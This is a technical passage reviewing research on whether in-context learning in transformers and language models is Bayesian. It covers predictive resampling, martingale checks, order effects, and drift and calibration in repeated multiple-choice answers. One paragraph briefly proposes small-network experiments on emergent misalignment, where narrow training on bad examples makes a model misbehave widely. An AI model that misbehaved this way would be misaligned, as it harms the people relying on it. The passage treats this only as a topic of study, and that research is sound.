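The prior can also change during training. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found *transient generalisation* in networks trained on between 16 and 128 tasks: error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the networks specialised in the training tasks. Networks trained on 362 or more tasks reached ridge regression and stayed there.

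Carroll and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In a Bayesian analysis of the network's weights, the preferred solution after $N$ training sequences is approximately the one with the lowest value of

$$N\cdot\text{loss}+\lambda\log N,$$

where $\lambda$ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose memorising has a loss that is lower by 0.01 per sequence and a complexity that is higher by 50. The simpler, generalising solution then wins until about 55,000 sequences, and memorising wins after that. Measurements of loss and complexity in the trained networks broadly followed the predicted pattern. But networks learn by gradual adjustment of their weights, not by Bayesian inference over them, so this is an analogy. It also predicts that memorising always wins in the end, and the paper has no firm explanation for the networks that never left ridge regression.

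Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found both phenomena in urn and classification problems as well as regression. They modelled a network's forecast as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising forecasts, with weights that depend on the number of tasks and the amount of training. With three adjustable parameters, this model predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

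### What the rollouts recovered

Aswadi and colleagues asked whether these phenomena also appear in the posteriors themselves. They trained a separate network for each number of tasks, using one random seed throughout.

| | Urn | Linear regression | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden task | Shares of 12 kinds of ball | 8 coefficients | Transition probabilities between 10 states |
| Number of training tasks | 1 to 4,096 | 1 to 65,536 | 4 to 2,048 |
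| Network parameters | 118,000 | 3.5 million | 100,000 |
| Prompt length | 16 draws | 8 input-outcome pairs | 8 states |
| Generated observations | 239 | 56 | 400 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 100 | 100 | 128 |
| Rollouts for the prior | 1,024 | 3,000 | 1,024 |

All these rollouts stay within the training length. At the end of each one, the researchers computed the share of each kind of ball, a least-squares fit, or the frequency of each transition. The regression network gave probabilities for 256 intervals of the outcome so that it could generate data, whereas the earlier regression networks predicted only an average. The researchers drew the inputs for the generated pairs from the known input distribution.

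They used two measures of how far a recovered distribution is from an exact one. If $U$ and $U'$ are independent draws from the recovered distribution, and $V$ and $V'$ from the exact one, the squared *energy distance* is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|U-V\|-\mathbb{E}\|U-U'\|-\mathbb{E}\|V-V'\|.$$

It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The *sliced Wasserstein distance* projects both sets of draws onto many random directions, sorts them along each direction, and averages the gaps between draws of equal rank. Both measures detect differences in spread that don't change the forecast. The Beta(7, 5) and Beta(28, 20) posteriors from the previous section both forecast heads with probability 7/12, but their Wasserstein distance is about 0.05.

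The method recovered the correct distributions when there were few training tasks. The examples use eight tasks for urns and regression and four for Markov chains. In each family, rollouts from an empty prompt gave values concentrated near the training tasks, so the networks had learned the memorising prior. When the prompt came from one of those tasks, the rollouts also matched the memorising posterior.

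The match was looser for Markov chains. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that 90 free parameters are harder to recover and that the network is small for the problem. The posterior they compared against also leaves out the information in the first state of the prompt. Their estimator probably contributes too, because it adds one to every transition count so that rarely visited states still give usable estimates. If a rollout visits each of the ten states about 40 times, the estimator puts a true probability of 0.5 at about 0.42.

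As the number of training tasks grew, the recovered posteriors in all three families moved from the memorising posterior towards the generalising one. The change was harder to see in the regression priors, because a large random sample of tasks looks much like the population it came from. Transient generalisation also appeared, with 32 tasks for urns and regression and 8 for Markov chains: the recovered posterior first approached the generalising posterior and later moved towards the memorising one.

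For urns, the threshold appeared in the recovered posteriors but not in the predictions on the same 16-draw prompts. The researchers explain that the network predicts more like a memoriser early in a sequence. Rollouts continue to 255 draws, so they also include the network's later behaviour. This makes them more sensitive but complicates the idea of a single implicit prior. A Bayesian would switch from one set of beliefs to the other only if the data favoured it, not because the sequence was longer.

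### Prompts unlike the training data

The most difficult result came from prompts that Aswadi and colleagues generated from new tasks. For urns with eight training tasks, the recovered posterior still matched the memorising one. For Markov chains with four tasks, it also matched, but less closely. For regression with eight tasks, it matched neither the memorising nor the generalising posterior.

The researchers give two possible explanations and say they do not know which is correct. The network's beliefs after such prompts may really differ from both references, or the network may violate the validity conditions, in which case the rollouts are not draws from any posterior. Stopping the rollouts early is unlikely to be the cause, since rollouts of the same length worked on familiar prompts.

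A general inability of small transformers to compute posteriors is also an unlikely cause. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal and Siddhartha R., 2025) reports that small transformers reproduced exact posteriors to within about a thousandth of a bit on problems where memorisation was impossible. A more likely cause is that the regression prompts were far outside the training data. An unfamiliar prompt has a lower log probability under a randomly chosen training task than under the task that generated it, and the average difference is about 15 nats for urns, 6 for Markov chains and 256 for regression. Training therefore had some influence on how the urn and Markov networks respond to unfamiliar prompts, but almost none on how the regression network does. Carroll and colleagues similarly warn that their own networks may not follow the ideal predictors on every input.

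This makes unusual beliefs plausible, but it doesn't rule out a failure of the method, because nothing in training would have made the forecasts after such prompts consistent with each other. Both explanations can also be true at once. For example, Wurgaft and colleagues describe networks as using a weighted average of the memorising and generalising forecasts. Suppose a network gives the two equal weight for the coins above. After 11 heads and 9 tails, they put the probability of heads at 0.765 and 0.545, so the network's forecast is 0.655. After one generated flip, its forecast falls to 0.651 on average.

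This network violates the martingale property even though both its components are exact Bayesian predictors. A Bayesian who was unsure which prior to use would also update the weights, assigning the generalising prior a probability of about 92% after this prompt. With the weights fixed at one half, every sufficiently long rollout would end with a share of heads of 0.2 or 0.8. Shorter rollouts would end before the share settled at either value, and their distribution would match neither reference.

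Aswadi and colleagues write that separating the explanations would require verifying the validity conditions for this network, and that no practical test exists. The drift in a forecast can be computed for given inputs, because it is an average over 256 possible outcomes and the network can evaluate each one. But the conditions concern infinitely long rollouts, and this network has room for only 64 pairs, unlike the coin networks of Fortini and colleagues.

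A more modest test would measure the drift at each of the 56 generated steps. If the total drift were large compared with the gap between the recovered posterior and the references, the method would probably be the cause of the gap. If the total were negligible, the gap would more likely come from the network's beliefs, though this would not show that the spread was right.

Another approach is to look for the posterior inside the network. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on dice, regression and Markov chains, and examined the hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. On sequences from the training tasks, much of the hidden state was a weighted average of "task vectors", one for each training task, with weights close to the exact posterior probabilities. On new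 tasks, networks that generalised used directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. These directions appeared only with enough training tasks.

Eight tasks may well be too few for a regression network to develop this second method. If the weights inside the network matched the posterior from its rollouts, that would be evidence of a genuine but unusual belief, whereas a mismatch would make the rollouts suspect. Aswadi and colleagues leave the relation between rollouts and internal representations to future work.

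They are equally cautious about language models, and write that it is unknown whether the method transfers to them directly. Ordinary text has no known prior or posterior to check the rollouts against. They propose using small networks to investigate questions that are hard to study in large models. One example is emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. A small network could learn from a mixture of behavioural "personas", and researchers could then use rollouts to track how its posterior over those personas changes after it sees bad examples.

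## Tests on language models with coins, numbers and patients

Aswadi and colleagues compared small networks' rollouts with a true posterior. Researchers can't do this for large language models because ordinary text has no known prior, but they can put data from a simple, known source in the prompt and check whether the rollouts behave like a Bayesian model's. Falck and colleagues ran the first direct test of this kind in 2024.

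### Imagined patients in a clinical trial

Their motivating example is a trial of a new headache drug. A company plans to test 100 patients, half on the new drug and half on ibuprofen, and record whether each is free of symptoms after four hours. After 50 patients, the company wants to know whether to stop early. It gives the 50 records to a language model, which may have learned useful background on ibuprofen in training, and has the model generate records for the remaining 50 patients one at a time. The company repeats this many times and continues the trial if the new drug does well enough on average across the completed datasets.

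This is predictive resampling with $n=m=50$. The order of the patients carries no information, so a model should treat them as exchangeable. If the model's predictions drift, the imagined patients can change the decision. Suppose drift raises the recovery rate among imagined patients on the new drug by 10 percentage points. Half of the patients are imagined, so the drug's overall recovery rate rises by about 5 points without any new evidence about the drug. Falck and colleagues use the term "introspective hallucination" for a model changing its own predictions, on average, by querying itself.

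### Three checks

The martingale property covers every event and every future step, so no experiment can confirm it completely. Falck and colleagues derive consequences of it that a sample of rollouts can refute. Take any step $j$ in a rollout. Under the martingale property, once the first $j$ observations are fixed, the next observation $y_{j+1}$ and any later one $y_{j+k}$ have the same distribution. For any function $g$, the difference $g(y_{j+k})-g(y_{j+1})$ is therefore zero on average. Multiplying it by a quantity $h$ that depends only on the observations generated so far doesn't change this, so

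$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(g(y_{j+k})-g(y_{j+1})\big)\,h(y_{n+1:j})\mid y_{1:n}\big]=0.$$

The martingale property holds if and only if this equation holds for every choice of $g$, $h$, $j$ and $k$. Falck and colleagues test two simple choices.

The first check sets $h=1$, so the expected value of $g(y)$ must be the same at every future step. For a coin, this means the expected share of heads must not change along the rollout. The test statistic is the average of $g(y)$ over the first half of each rollout minus its average over the second half, averaged over all rollouts. For numerical data, the researchers use both $g(y)=y$ and $g(y)=y^2$, since $y^2$ can reveal a change in variance.

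The second check sets $g(y)=y$ and $h=y_j$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_{j+k}-y_{j+1})\,y_j\mid y_{1:n}\big]=0.$$

Later changes must be uncorrelated with earlier values. The persistent weather from earlier, where each day repeats the last with probability 0.9, violates this condition. It passes the first check because, well into a rollout, every day is sunny with probability 1/2. But after a sunny day, the probability of sun is 0.9 for the next day and 0.82 for the day after. Half of all days are sunny, so the expectation above is $\tfrac12(0.82-0.9)=-0.04$ instead of zero.

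When the second check fails, the epistemic uncertainty also has no definite value. For a Bayesian model of a coin, the covariance between any two future flips equals the posterior variance of the bias. This relation gave the value of 1/12 for the coin of unknown bias. In the weather example, the covariance is 0.20 for neighbouring days and 0.16 for days two apart, so the "posterior variance" depends on which pair of days one picks.

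The third check tests whether the posterior has the right width, which the first two do not. The three urns described earlier, which add different numbers of balls per flip, would pass the first two checks, although their posterior standard deviations range from 0.07 to 0.25. If the data come from the Bayesian's model, a posterior draw and the true parameter have the same distribution given the data, so the posterior variance equals the squared error of the posterior mean, on average over datasets. For ordinary models this squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the standard deviation across rollouts should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

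Falck and colleagues measure the spread by the interquartile range, the width of the interval that holds the middle half of the rollouts. They always generate half as many flips as the prompt contains and compute the share of heads among the generated flips alone. This share has about three times the variance of the posterior, by the formula given earlier. The factor is nearly the same at every $n$, so it hardly affects how fast the spread shrinks. The spread should fall by slightly more than half as the number of real flips rises from 20 to 100.

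### The experiments

The tests used three kinds of data and covered six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two sizes of GPT-3, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

| | Coins | Numbers | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Probability of "1" is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | Normal, variance 1, mean −1, 0 or 1 | Disease probability 0.7 with fever, 0.3 without |
| Real observations $n$ | 20, 50 or 100 | 20, 50 or 100 | 80 or 100 |
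| Generated observations $m$ | $n/2$ or $2n$ | $n/2$ or $2n$ | $n/2$ |
| Rollouts | 200 | 200 | 80 |

(For the patients, the main text and the appendix give different values of $n$.) Each prompt described the source and stated that the observations were independent draws from the same distribution. The coin prompt stated that the coin lands on 1 with an unknown probability $p$, then listed the results as digits. Replacing the digits with words such as "tiger" and "hedgehog" made no important difference. The patient prompt gave each person's fever status and diagnosis in words. The researchers tested patients with and without fever separately, which reduced the problem to two coin tasks.

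A model must not be able to tell the real data from its own output, or it could treat them differently. OpenAI offered GPT-4 only through a chat interface that labels the user's text and the model's text, so the researchers requested one observation at a time and moved each one into the user's part of the prompt. The extra cost limited the GPT-4 tests to the patients and the shorter coin records.

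Even an exact Bayesian would not get a statistic of exactly zero from 200 rollouts. To allow for chance, Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure 300 times with a reference Bayesian model, which had a flat prior for the coins and a very wide normal prior for the numbers. They counted a language model as failing if its statistic fell outside the middle 95% of the statistics from these runs. They also discarded rollouts with extreme averages, so that a few of them would not determine the result. Even an exact Bayesian would fail about one check in twenty by chance, so an isolated failure is only weak evidence that a language model is not Bayesian.

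### What the models did

With 50 coin flips in the prompt and 25 generated, most models stayed within the reference band on both martingale checks. The main exception was GPT-4, for the coins with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5. Failures were more frequent with 100 generated flips. The violations became more severe when Llama 2 and Mistral generated 1,000 flips from a record of 100. The expected value rose throughout the rollouts, so both models produced 1s more and more often.

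The good results on short rollouts are weaker evidence than they appear, because short rollouts can miss a small drift that longer ones would reveal. For 200 rollouts of a nearly fair coin, chance alone gives the first statistic a 95% range of about ±0.028 with 25 generated flips and ±0.014 with 100. If a model's forecast rises by 0.001 with every flip, the two halves of a rollout differ by about 0.0125 with 25 flips, which is well inside the range, and by 0.05 with 100 flips, which is far outside it.

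A failure on the long test can also be harmless, because the test can detect differences a fifth the size of the posterior standard deviation, which is about 0.07 for a nearly fair coin after 50 flips. In practice, the size of a violation matters more than whether it falls outside the band.

The models had more trouble with numbers. With a mean of −1, 100 real draws and 50 generated ones, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. With a mean of 0, the models often passed on short rollouts. Numbers may be harder partly because one such as 1.3 takes several tokens, so the model has to get both the distribution and the relation between the digits right.

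GPT-3.5 failed in another way, by generating numbers with too little variance (0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.74). If a Bayesian accepts the prompt's statement that the variance is 1, their predictions can't have a variance below 1, because uncertainty about the mean only adds to it. A Bayesian who ignored that statement and estimated the variance from the data could go lower, but an estimate from 100 draws would be as low as 0.71 only about 1% of the time. Sampling from the correct distribution at a temperature of about 0.7 would reduce the variance by the same amount.

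In the patient task, both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, deviated from the reference. This task is the closest to the clinical trial, although it has only one symptom and no treatment.

Falck and colleagues ran the third check on the fair coin with short rollouts, the only setting in which all the models had roughly satisfied the martingale property.

- **Llama 2** had a spread that shrank too slowly as the prompt grew.
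- **GPT-3.5** also had a spread that shrank too slowly. With few real flips its rollouts were overconfident, meaning that they differed too little.
- **Mistral and the larger GPT-3** came closest to the Bayesian rate, but individual runs of GPT-3 still fell outside the reference band.

The researchers also compared the models with *fractional* posteriors, which count each observation as a fraction $\alpha$ of an observation. Their spread is about $1/\sqrt\alpha$ times that of the ordinary posterior but shrinks at the same rate. A model that merely gave its data too little weight would follow such a curve. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did not, so no single factor would correct their uncertainty estimates.

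GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models in the test, generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suggest that the tuning may be the cause, since they regard GPT-3.5 as otherwise similar to the larger GPT-3. This is plausible because such tuning can distort probabilities, but comparing two commercial models can't isolate its effect.

The researchers fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3, which had done badly on the coins, on 10,000 sequences of flips with biases drawn from a flat prior. It then came closer to the martingale property but still did not pass every check. The small transformers of Fortini and colleagues learned nearly drift-free predictions for coins, but general-purpose language models don't seem to learn them from text or from brief fine-tuning.

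### Is in-context learning "not Bayesian"?

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Part of this conclusion follows logically. Every exchangeable sequence has the martingale property, so a model without the property is not exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, such a model can't be predicting like a Bayesian who treats the data as independent draws given a hidden parameter, whatever prior that Bayesian uses.

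The reference model's prior affects only the width of the band in the first two checks, because both statistics average zero under any prior. Falck and colleagues compared their flat prior with a Beta(1, 11) prior, which strongly favours low probabilities. In one of the coin tests with 50 flips, the bands differed by about 0.0001. More generally, all priors that meet some mild conditions lead to nearly the same posterior when there is enough data, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

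The prior has more influence on the third check. A Bayesian with a strong prior near one half would start with a small spread that shrank slowly. With a Beta(100, 100) prior, the posterior's standard deviation falls only from 0.034 to 0.029 between 20 and 100 balanced flips. Such a prior could explain why GPT-3.5 was overconfident on short records, but it would also keep the spread small on long records, where GPT-3.5 had a larger spread than the reference. Falck and colleagues argue informally that no reasonable prior fits both results.

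The logical argument does not rule out a Bayesian with a different model of the data. The ideal predictor of Xie and colleagues, for example, averages over hidden concepts by Bayes' rule without treating the examples as exchangeable. A good model of text might also allow for the possibility that a person made up the coin flips, in which case they would alternate too often. The prompt contradicts this, but a text predictor may still give it some probability. Falck and colleagues go too far when they write that a violation rules out any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning. A language model that samples from its own predictions always follows the conditional probabilities of some joint distribution, even if that distribution describes coins poorly.

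This defence does little to help in the clinical trial. The company knows that the order of its patients does not matter, so a model that assumes otherwise gives the wrong uncertainty, even if it is coherent.

The results are also compatible with an approximately Bayesian model. A transformer's design does not enforce the martingale property exactly, and Falck and colleagues kept most rollouts short because even rare errors accumulate. They propose that errors in the quantities used to compute the posterior variance must shrink faster than $1/n$, since the variance itself shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. By this standard, a model that forecasts well can still be useless for measuring epistemic uncertainty on long records, where little of that uncertainty remains.

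The artificial tasks limit how far the results generalise. Falck and colleagues chose them because the right answer is known and nothing else can explain a failure. Coin flips may be unusually hard for a model trained on human writing, or unusually easy because each flip takes a single token. The experiments do not show how large the drift would be with realistic medical records.

### Does the order of the examples explain the violations?

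Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, dispute how to interpret the violations. They argue that it is unfair to expect a model that uses position information to make Bayesian predictions for every ordering, and that it should instead be judged on whether it predicts well on average over random orderings.

In a revised version, they express this in terms of log loss. Let $b$ be the Bayesian forecast, $q_\sigma$ the model's forecast when the examples are in order $\sigma$, and $\bar q$ the average of $q_\sigma$ over orderings. Then

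$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\big[\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_\sigma)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0.$$

The left side is the average extra loss from using a single ordering. The first term on the right is the extra loss of the averaged forecast, and $J$ is the extra loss from depending on order. If the right forecast for heads is 0.5 and a model gives 0.6 for half of the orderings and 0.4 for the rest, the averaged forecast is exactly right and $J$ is about 0.02 nats. Averaging over orderings removes $J$ and never increases the expected loss.

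The order of the data affects the forecasts. Chlon and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, binary sequences with the same number of 1s in different orders. The standard deviation of its forecast across orderings was 0.10 for sequences of 20 and 0.05 for sequences of 200, whereas an exact Bayesian's forecast would not vary. The posterior for a balanced coin has a standard deviation of 0.10 after 20 flips and 0.035 after 200, so the arbitrary choice of order moved the forecast by at least as much as the entire epistemic uncertainty.

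To find the cause, they trained small transformers on coin flips with different ways of encoding position. A network without position information was insensitive to order, as its design guaranteed. With position information, the standard deviation across orderings of 20 flips was between about 0.0001 and 0.002, which confirms that position information makes order effects possible. But the effect in GPT-4o mini was at least 50 times larger, so most of it must come from what that model learned, or failed to learn, rather than from position encoding itself.

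Chlon and colleagues also measured the average size of the change in the log probability of a symbol when the model sees one more observation. This does not test the martingale property, because a Bayesian's forecast also moves with every observation, and the property requires only that the signed changes in the forecast average zero. For GPT-4o mini the average size fell from 0.74 at the tenth symbol to 0.26 at the fiftieth, which they present as a violation that fades with longer prompts. With a flat prior and the same balanced sequences, the exact Bayesian values are about 0.11 and 0.02, so GPT-4o mini went from about 7 times the Bayesian value to about 13 times.

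Their theoretical result has a similar weakness. They prove that a transformer's total log loss on $n$ coin flips, averaged over orderings, exceeds the unavoidable loss by at most the order of $\sqrt{n\log n}$. The excess per flip goes to zero, as it does for a Bayesian, but a Bayesian's total excess grows far more slowly, like $\tfrac12\log n$. The proof also assumes that after $t$ flips the forecast is within a multiple of $1/\sqrt t$ of the observed frequency. The posterior standard deviation for a fair coin is about $0.5/\sqrt t$, so the theorem holds even if the errors are as large as the uncertainty that predictive resampling is supposed to measure.

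The best evidence for approximately Bayesian forecasts comes from regression. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, pairs of digits from a noisy linear relation and compared its forecasts for the next digit with exact Bayesian ones. The correlation between the two sets of mean forecasts rose from 0.94 with 25 examples to 0.99 with 100, and the divergence from the Bayesian distribution fell from 0.39 to 0.13 bits. However, the test covered only single forecasts, so it doesn't establish how the model would behave in a rollout.

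The order of the real data can't explain the results of Falck and colleagues. They reshuffled the data for every rollout in the martingale checks, so their statistics already average over its orderings, and the drift remained. The steady rise towards 1 in the longest rollouts is also in one direction, whereas order effects should average out in Chlon and colleagues' account. Position could still play a part, because generated flips always come later in the prompt than real ones, and averaging over orderings of the real data would not correct that.

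The three-toss example from Mittal and colleagues showed that even a forecast that ignores order completely would not be enough. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) also shuffles the examples and averages the forecasts, but it treats independence from order as only one of the conditions for exchangeability. Shuffling is a sensible precaution when order is irrelevant, but Chlon and colleagues did not test whether it reduces drift in rollouts.

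### Later models

Falck and colleagues tested models from 2020 to 2023, so their results give little information about the size of the drift in current systems. Nobody appears to have repeated their three checks on models released in 2025 or 2026. Later coin experiments use somewhat newer models but measure only forecasts of the next flip.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested open models including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral. All favoured heads before seeing any flips. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias, which supports the suspicion that descriptions in a prompt may have little effect. Example flips had much more effect, and forecasts moved towards the true bias as the number of flips grew.

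The models' updates differed somewhat from those expected for a coin with a fixed bias. They fit a rule that multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each new flip, where $\gamma=1$ is ordinary Bayesian updating. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so a flip lost half its weight after five or six more flips, and 0.47 for the instruction-tuned version. Tuning also lowered $\gamma$ for Gemma but raised it for Mistral.

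Such a model would pass both martingale checks and still give a useless posterior. After a long record, the rule with $\gamma=0.88$ gives every new flip a constant weight of 0.12, which produces no drift. But if the rollouts start from a forecast of 0.5, their forecasts after 50 generated flips would have a standard deviation of about 0.36, whereas the correct posterior after 100 real flips has a standard deviation of 0.05. The third check would reveal this, because the spread would not shrink as the record grew. However, Gupta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ on sequences in which the coin's bias switched from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway, where forgetting old flips is reasonable. The models might forget less with a steady coin.

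*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 a series of 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to one half. The larger models distinguished the coins better but often overreacted, with forecasts much nearer to 0 or 1 than the Bayesian ones. At least among these models from 2024, the larger ones were not reliably closer to the Bayesian answer. In a rollout, forecasts more extreme than the observed frequency would make later forecasts more extreme still, much as happens at a low sampling temperature.

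More recent work on rollouts mostly uses questions with a fixed set of answers instead of coins. For these questions, *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) also reports a violation of the martingale property in the first few steps.

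## Asking a language model the same question repeatedly

A multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers, so researchers can read a language model's exact probability for each one instead of estimating it from samples. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), by SongEun Kim, Seungyoo Lee and colleagues, uses these probabilities to look for drift in ordinary question answering. Edwin Fong, who co-wrote the original paper on martingale posteriors, is among the authors.

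In *prompted predictive resampling*, the model writes a long list of answers to one question, and each answer stays in the prompt while the model generates the next. There are no real observations, so $n=0$ and the model generates all $m$ answers. Let $p_m(a)$ be the probability that the model assigns to answer $a$ after $m$ answers. The martingale property and the martingale posterior then mean the same as for the coin, with $p_m(a)$ in place of the forecast for heads.

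### A list of a hundred answers

The prompt for Llama 3.1 8B is to write 100 letters, one per line. The model must first assign a probability to each option, then draw every letter independently from those probabilities, ignoring the letters already written. The prompt includes examples of the format, such as a run of Ds for a model that is certain of D. The prompt for OLMo 3 7B also bans repeating patterns such as ABAB. Both models are instruction-tuned because the method depends on their following the format.

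These instructions conflict with the method's purpose. A model that followed them exactly would draw all 100 letters from one fixed forecast, which gives a martingale posterior of zero width, as with the coin. Any genuine spread between long rollouts therefore comes from the model not following the instructions exactly.

Kim and colleagues used 200 questions from the CommonsenseQA benchmark (five options per question), 200 from the harder part of ARC (a set of school science questions), and all 100 from TinyMMLU (a short version of a broad knowledge test). They dropped questions for which more than half of the rollouts broke the format.

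### Drift in the first few answers

On a CommonsenseQA question the paper uses as an illustration, Llama's average forecast shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Checking for a steady average is a weak test, similar to the first of the three checks by Falck and colleagues, which persistent weather passes even though it drifts. The researchers acknowledge that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient.

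Their main measure is stricter because it holds the earlier answers fixed. Let $p_m^{(k)}$ be the forecast, given the first $m$ answers, for the $k$-th answer after them, averaged over the answers in between. The measure is the average distance between $p_m^{(k)}$ and $p_m^{(1)}$, which is zero under the martingale property. They estimated it on 50 questions, for some of the most likely histories of up to eight answers. Both models' forecasts drifted most at the start of the list under both distance measures they used.

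Kim and colleagues tentatively suggest that the list of past answers gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty. The list repeats the same letter if the model is confident and contains a mixture if it is unsure. In their account, a few letters provide too little information to settle the forecast, but a longer list provides enough. They compare the early phase to the "burn-in" of MCMC, the initial steps that statisticians discard because the simulation has not yet reached its stable state.

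The comparison is misleading in one respect, because the results of an MCMC simulation are not supposed to depend on where it started, whereas a martingale posterior exists only because early answers lead different rollouts to settle in different places. With two options, a flat prior and no real data, the first five draws produce $5/7$ of the final variance, by the same calculation as for the coin earlier. The drift therefore occurs during the draws that should produce most of the spread.

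Early drift in a list of answers may also have a simpler explanation in how models write lists, with little connection to the question. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that when models list random numbers, the first and second values do not follow the requested distribution. For normal distributions, the first value always fell within a very narrow range.

An exploratory test extended the method to worked solutions. The 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 3.1 wrote a series of solutions to each of 50 mathematics problems and 50 graduate-level science questions. The researchers converted each solution to a list of numbers representing its content, averaged these over rollouts, and compared averages five steps apart. The averages differed most at the start and grew closer later. Solutions becoming more similar in style could also produce this result, so it is weaker evidence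 than the exact answer probabilities.

### Seed answers

The drift shrinks if the prompt already contains some answers. In *answer seeding*, the model first answers the question in separate requests, each with a plain prompt that asks for a single letter. These answers then go at the start of the list. Five seed answers removed most of the early drift in the paper's illustration, and seeding also reduced drift across the benchmarks.

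Seeding also had a large effect on accuracy. The researchers averaged the answer frequencies over rollouts and took the most frequent answer. Without seeds, Llama got 50% of the CommonsenseQA questions right, compared with 78% when asked directly. One seed raised accuracy to 74%, and five seeds restored it to 78%. The other benchmarks and OLMo showed a similar pattern. The stable state that a model reaches without seeds can therefore give much less accurate answers than asking the model directly.

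Seeding probably shifts the centre of the posterior, because the model seems to follow the seeds despite the prompt's instruction to ignore earlier answers. A jump from 50% to 78% is hard to reconcile with an unchanged average. Kim and colleagues argue that the centre does not shift, because averaging over random seeds should recover the unseeded result. That would follow if the seeds came from the same distribution as the first answers in the list, but they come from a different prompt.

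### Training the stable state into the model

Long lists are slow to generate, so the researchers also fine-tuned the models to reach the stable state sooner. Their *self-consistency loss* compares forecasts at two distances ahead, $k_1<k_2$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{k_1<k_2}\Big[-\sum_a p_m^{(k_2)}(a)\,\log p_m^{(k_1)}(a)\Big].$$

Training treats the later forecast $p_m^{(k_2)}$ as a fixed target and moves the earlier one towards it. In practice the later forecast is an average over several rollouts, and $k_2$ is at most 6. All the training questions came from CommonsenseQA.

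A theorem in the paper connects the loss to the martingale property. If the KL divergence between forecasts at any two distances is at most $\varepsilon$, the probabilities they assign to any answer differ by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, or about 7 percentage points for $\varepsilon=0.01$. The theorem requires this bound on the KL divergence at all distances, but training covers only six steps. The researchers consider six steps enough because the instability occurs only at the beginning.

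The tuned models drifted much less than the originals on all three benchmarks, and least when the prompt also contained seeds. But the loss includes no correct answers, and a model can minimise the divergence by giving the same forecast whatever the list contains. Fine-tuning could therefore reduce both drift and spread by making the model less responsive to its earlier answers. The drift measure can't rule this out. It averages over a limited number of rollouts, so even without real drift, a model whose forecasts move less tends to score lower.

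The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA. *Calibration error* is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

| Method | Llama: accuracy | Llama: calibration error | Llama: log loss | OLMo: accuracy | OLMo: calibration error | OLMo: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 78% | 0.107 | 3.04 | 75% | 0.184 | 1.15 |
| List, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 | 1.52 | 57% | 0.229 | 1.26 |
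| List, 5 seeds | 78% | 0.197 | 0.88 | 73% | 0.236 | 1.26 |
| Tuned, 1 seed | 78% | 0.114 | 0.97 | 74% | 0.151 | 1.17 |
| Tuned, 5 seeds | 77% | 0.067 | 0.79 | 77% | 0.159 | 1.75 |

The conference summary of *From Drift to Coherence* says that the stabilised forecasts "drastically improve uncertainty calibration". This is fair for Llama with tuning and five seeds, which had a lower calibration error than direct questions on all three benchmarks. For OLMo, the same combination had a higher log loss than direct questions on all three. With seeding but no tuning, both models had a higher calibration error on CommonsenseQA than with direct questions. The paper itself notes that less drift did not always mean better calibration.

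Llama's log loss also improved so much in large part because its direct answers were extremely overconfident. Giving each of the five options a probability of 20% would have a log loss of 1.61, about half that of the direct answers. A much simpler correction would have worked nearly as well as tuning. If we give Llama's direct answer a probability of 78% on every question and split the rest equally among the other options, the log loss is 0.83. The gain therefore need not come from coherence, although this correction requires some labelled questions to estimate Llama's accuracy and the list method does not.

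More importantly, none of these results use the spread between rollouts. The researchers averaged the frequencies over long lists for the original models, and used the forecast for the next answer after the seeds for the tuned ones. For a coherent model, the average just returns the first forecast, so only the spread could add information. The paper does not test whether the spread is right.

### What the repeated answers stand for

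Asking a model the same question again produces another answer but no new observation of the world. How much the answers should vary depends on what we take them to represent. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and the model gives A a probability of 60%.

| What the answers stand for | Forecast for A after one A | Standard deviation of A's final share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from the model's own forecast | 60% | 0 |
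| The one correct answer, written out repeatedly | 100% | 0.49 |
| Answers from many people, with a Beta(3, 2) distribution for the share who choose A | 67% | 0.20 |

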